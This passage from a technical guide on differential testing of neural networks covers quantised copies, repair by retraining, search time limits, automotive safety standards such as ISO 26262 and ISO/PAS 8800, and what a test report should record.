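For ResNet-50, retraining removed 445 disagreements and created 438. A developer who checked only the original 469 images would have reported a repair rate of 95 per cent, although the total number of disagreements fell by less than 2 per cent. In every row, new disagreements offset more than two-thirds of the apparent repair. Hu and colleagues conclude that retraining fails to reduce the total, which is a little too strong, since the total for NiN fell by a quarter.

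A likely reason is that retraining changes the weights, so quantising them again produces different rounding errors. The quantised copy's decision boundary then differs from the original's in new places. Hu and colleagues found that disagreements mostly occurred where the two highest probabilities were close, and any network has many such inputs. Training on particular images moves the boundary near those images but doesn't change how the weights are rounded.

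Quantisation-aware training, which imitates the rounding while the network learns, deals with the cause more directly. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the average change in accuracy after quantisation was no larger than with ordinary training. For one kind of CIFAR-10 copy, however, the average change rose from 0.20 to 0.77 percentage points.

### A fair test of a repair

To test a repair fairly, a developer needs disagreement inputs that weren't used to make it. The developer should divide these inputs by the starting input they came from, so that two nearly identical images made from one photograph don't end up in both the repair set and the test set. Tian and colleagues kept each starting image and its disagreement input in the same set. Testing on inputs found by a different tool then shows whether the repair works beyond one kind of alteration, and testing on ordinary labelled data shows whether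 it caused regressions.

The developer also needs a control, such as the same network retrained for the same time with the same number of extra ordinary images. The table gives invented results for a network retrained on 800 finds.

| Test set | Retrained on finds | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 800 finds used for retraining | 780 fixed | 90 fixed |
| 200 other finds from the same tool | 130 fixed | 22 fixed |
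| 200 finds from another tool | 70 fixed | 20 fixed |
| 10,000 ordinary images | 60 repairs, 75 regressions | 65 repairs, 60 regressions |

The repair rate of 97.5 per cent in the first row may only show that the network memorised those images. The repair fixed 65 per cent of the first tool's other finds and 35 per cent of the second tool's. The control fixed about 10 per cent of each, so the finds themselves account for gains of about 54 and 25 percentage points. On ordinary images, the repaired network made 15 more errors than before, but McNemar's statistic for that change is about 1.7, so it could be due to chance.

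Whether this repair is worthwhile depends on the inputs the network will receive. If they often contain the kind of noise that the tools add, a gain of 25 points on inputs found by another tool may justify some risk of regressions. The developer should also rerun the original search on the repaired network, with the same time limit, and have people check the new inputs it finds. Tian and colleagues did this and found that the search could still produce disagreements after their repair.

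### Back-to-back testing in safety standards

Car makers already use a form of differential testing as safety evidence. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, lists back-to-back testing as a method for verifying software. According to Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, the standard recommends back-to-back tests between model and code, where applicable, for the two lower safety levels (ASIL A and B) and highly recommends them for the two higher ones (C and D).

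"Model" here normally means an engineer's executable design, such as a block diagram of a braking controller, not a trained network. The engineer tests the design against the requirements, uses a program to generate code from it, and then runs the same test cases on the code. MathWorks, which makes widely used modelling software, says the purpose is to show that the generated code behaves the same way as the model. If the design gives a braking force of 0.30 and the code gives 0.35, the engineer can usually attribute the difference to the code or how it was generated.

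This works because the engineer has already checked the design and can treat it as the reference. PikeTec's *back to back testing*, another supplier's guide, explains that the test cases need not be meaningful under the requirements, since the reference supplies the expected value. The code should match the design even for a combination of sensor readings that no car would produce. Two separately trained networks don't have to match, because neither is the specification for the other. If they disagree on a meaningless image, there may be no right answer.

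Like other comparisons, back-to-back testing misses errors that both versions share, so engineers rely on reviews and requirements-based tests to find mistakes in the design. Those tests are much weaker for a trained network because it has no complete specification.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed the software requirements of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and judged the comparison of model and code not applicable to machine-learning components. That is right for two separately trained networks, but it seems too broad for a network and a converted or compressed copy. The developer wants the copy to behave like the original, so the original can serve as the reference for testing whether it does. A successful test would support the claim that the copy reproduces the original's answers, but showing that those answers are safe would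 require other evidence.

Later standards deal with AI more directly. Technical report ISO/IEC 29119-11 (2020) lists back-to-back testing among its black-box techniques for AI-based systems. For cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle presents no unreasonable risk. It mainly covers machine learning.

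The British Standards Institution's guide *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) summarises the specification's verification requirements. Developers must test the AI system against its safety requirements, cover the specified range of inputs, and give every test case pass/fail criteria. They should derive the cases by suitable methods, such as analysing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. The summary does not mention comparing separately trained networks.

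A disagreement alone would not meet these requirements, because agreement between two networks is not a criterion for safe behaviour. But once a person has established the right answer, the input can become a test case with a clear pass or fail. Differential testing would then find the test cases, and the evidence would come from the labels.

BSI's worked example, a stop-sign detector, shows where differential testing could fit. The developers train many candidate networks and select the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. They could keep some of the rejected candidates as reference networks with little extra effort, but these would probably share training data with the chosen network and so share some of its errors. BSI also requires people who were not involved in development to create the verification data, and the same independence would be valuable when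 adjudicating disagreements between networks.

Every confirmed fault also creates work for developers. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as requiring them to carefully assess each failure on a test set, at every safety level. They contrast this with hardware, where a very low rate of random failures is acceptable. They would also require an analysis of why each test passed or failed, since a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. 80,000 unexamined findings would therefore be a poor basis for a safety argument.

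### Claims that a search can and cannot support

Differential testing best supports the claim that a network has a particular fault. If people agree that an image shows a 4 and the network always classifies it as a 9, the network has that fault. One such image is enough evidence, however the search found it.

Comparing a new version of a model with the old one supports a similar claim, that the new version fails on these particular cases, which the old one handled correctly. Showing that the change in data or design caused these failures requires the retraining controls described earlier.

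A search that finds no disagreement shows only that this tool, with these starting inputs, changes and time limit, found none. The time limit can matter a lot. For one quantised CIFAR-10 network, PlainNet-20, DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image when Tian and colleagues allowed 180 seconds. It succeeded for 77 per cent of the images with 15 seconds, 44 per cent with 10 and only 11 per cent with 5. A tester who stopped at 5 seconds could have wrongly concluded that the quantised network behaved like the original.

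If the tester draws 300 starting images at random and the search finds no disagreement from any of them, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the search would succeed on at most about 1 per cent of such images. The calculation is the same as in an audit of agreed inputs, but the search's success rate is different from the network's failure rate.

The disagreements a search finds cannot give a failure rate, because searched inputs are not a sample of the inputs in use. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, but the original and the copy disagreed on only 0.62 per cent of ordinary test images. Using the search's success rate to estimate disagreement on ordinary images would give a figure about 160 times too high. Tian and colleagues argue that the inputs they find are likely to resemble real ones, since the alterations imitate effects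 such as dirt on a lens and sensor noise. That is a reason to take the faults seriously, but a realistic kind of noise may still be rare, and the search chooses the particular noise that makes the networks disagree.

A search can, however, identify a condition worth measuring. Hu and colleagues found that LeNet-1 and one of its 8-bit copies disagreed on 14 of 10,000 ordinary digits and on 542 when the digits had artificial fog. If 5 per cent of the digits in use were foggy in this way, the overall disagreement rate would be

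0.95 × 0.14% + 0.05 × 5.42% ≈ 0.40%

With 20 per cent foggy digits, the overall error rate would be about 1.2 per cent. After finding several disagreements in fog, a tester can therefore label a random sample of foggy inputs and combine its error rate with the rate for clear inputs. The estimate depends on the random samples and on knowing how common fog is, not on the number of disagreements found.

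A search for disagreements also does not show that the networks are right where they agree, which requires a separate audit of agreed inputs. Salay and Czarnecki cite a proposal to run two autopilots in one car and record when they disagree, because such moments are likely to be difficult. Comparing networks during use in this way could collect valuable test cases from real roads, but it would not replace the audit.

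Repairing a model can make earlier safety evidence out of date. Once a developer has trained the model on the inputs that testing found, its success on them shows little about how it handles other inputs, so the safety argument needs tests on new inputs. Results from the old version don't automatically apply to the repaired one either, since retraining may have changed answers that used to be right.

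### What to record

A reviewer can judge these claims only if the report of the tests includes enough detail. Developers may not need a new format for it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI, and notes that test documentation for any AI system can meet the existing requirements. For a differential test, the report should include:

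- the exact versions of the networks, their numerical formats, the software and device that ran them, and any training data or components they share;
- the definition of a disagreement, including any tolerance;
- the source and number of the starting inputs and how the tester chose them;
- the search tool, its settings, the changes it could make, its random seeds, and the limit on time or queries;
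- the number of starting inputs that led to a disagreement and the number that did not;
- the number of finds left after removing duplicates and invalid inputs, with the method used for each check;
- who adjudicated the finds, what instructions they had, how often they disagreed, and how they treated inputs with several acceptable answers;
- each confirmed fault, with the input, the networks' answers, the correct answer and the suspected cause;
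- the size and result of any audit of inputs on which the networks agreed;
- the finds used for repair, and the repaired network's results on new finds, another tool's finds and ordinary data;
- the claim that the developer bases on the results, and the conditions of use to which it applies.
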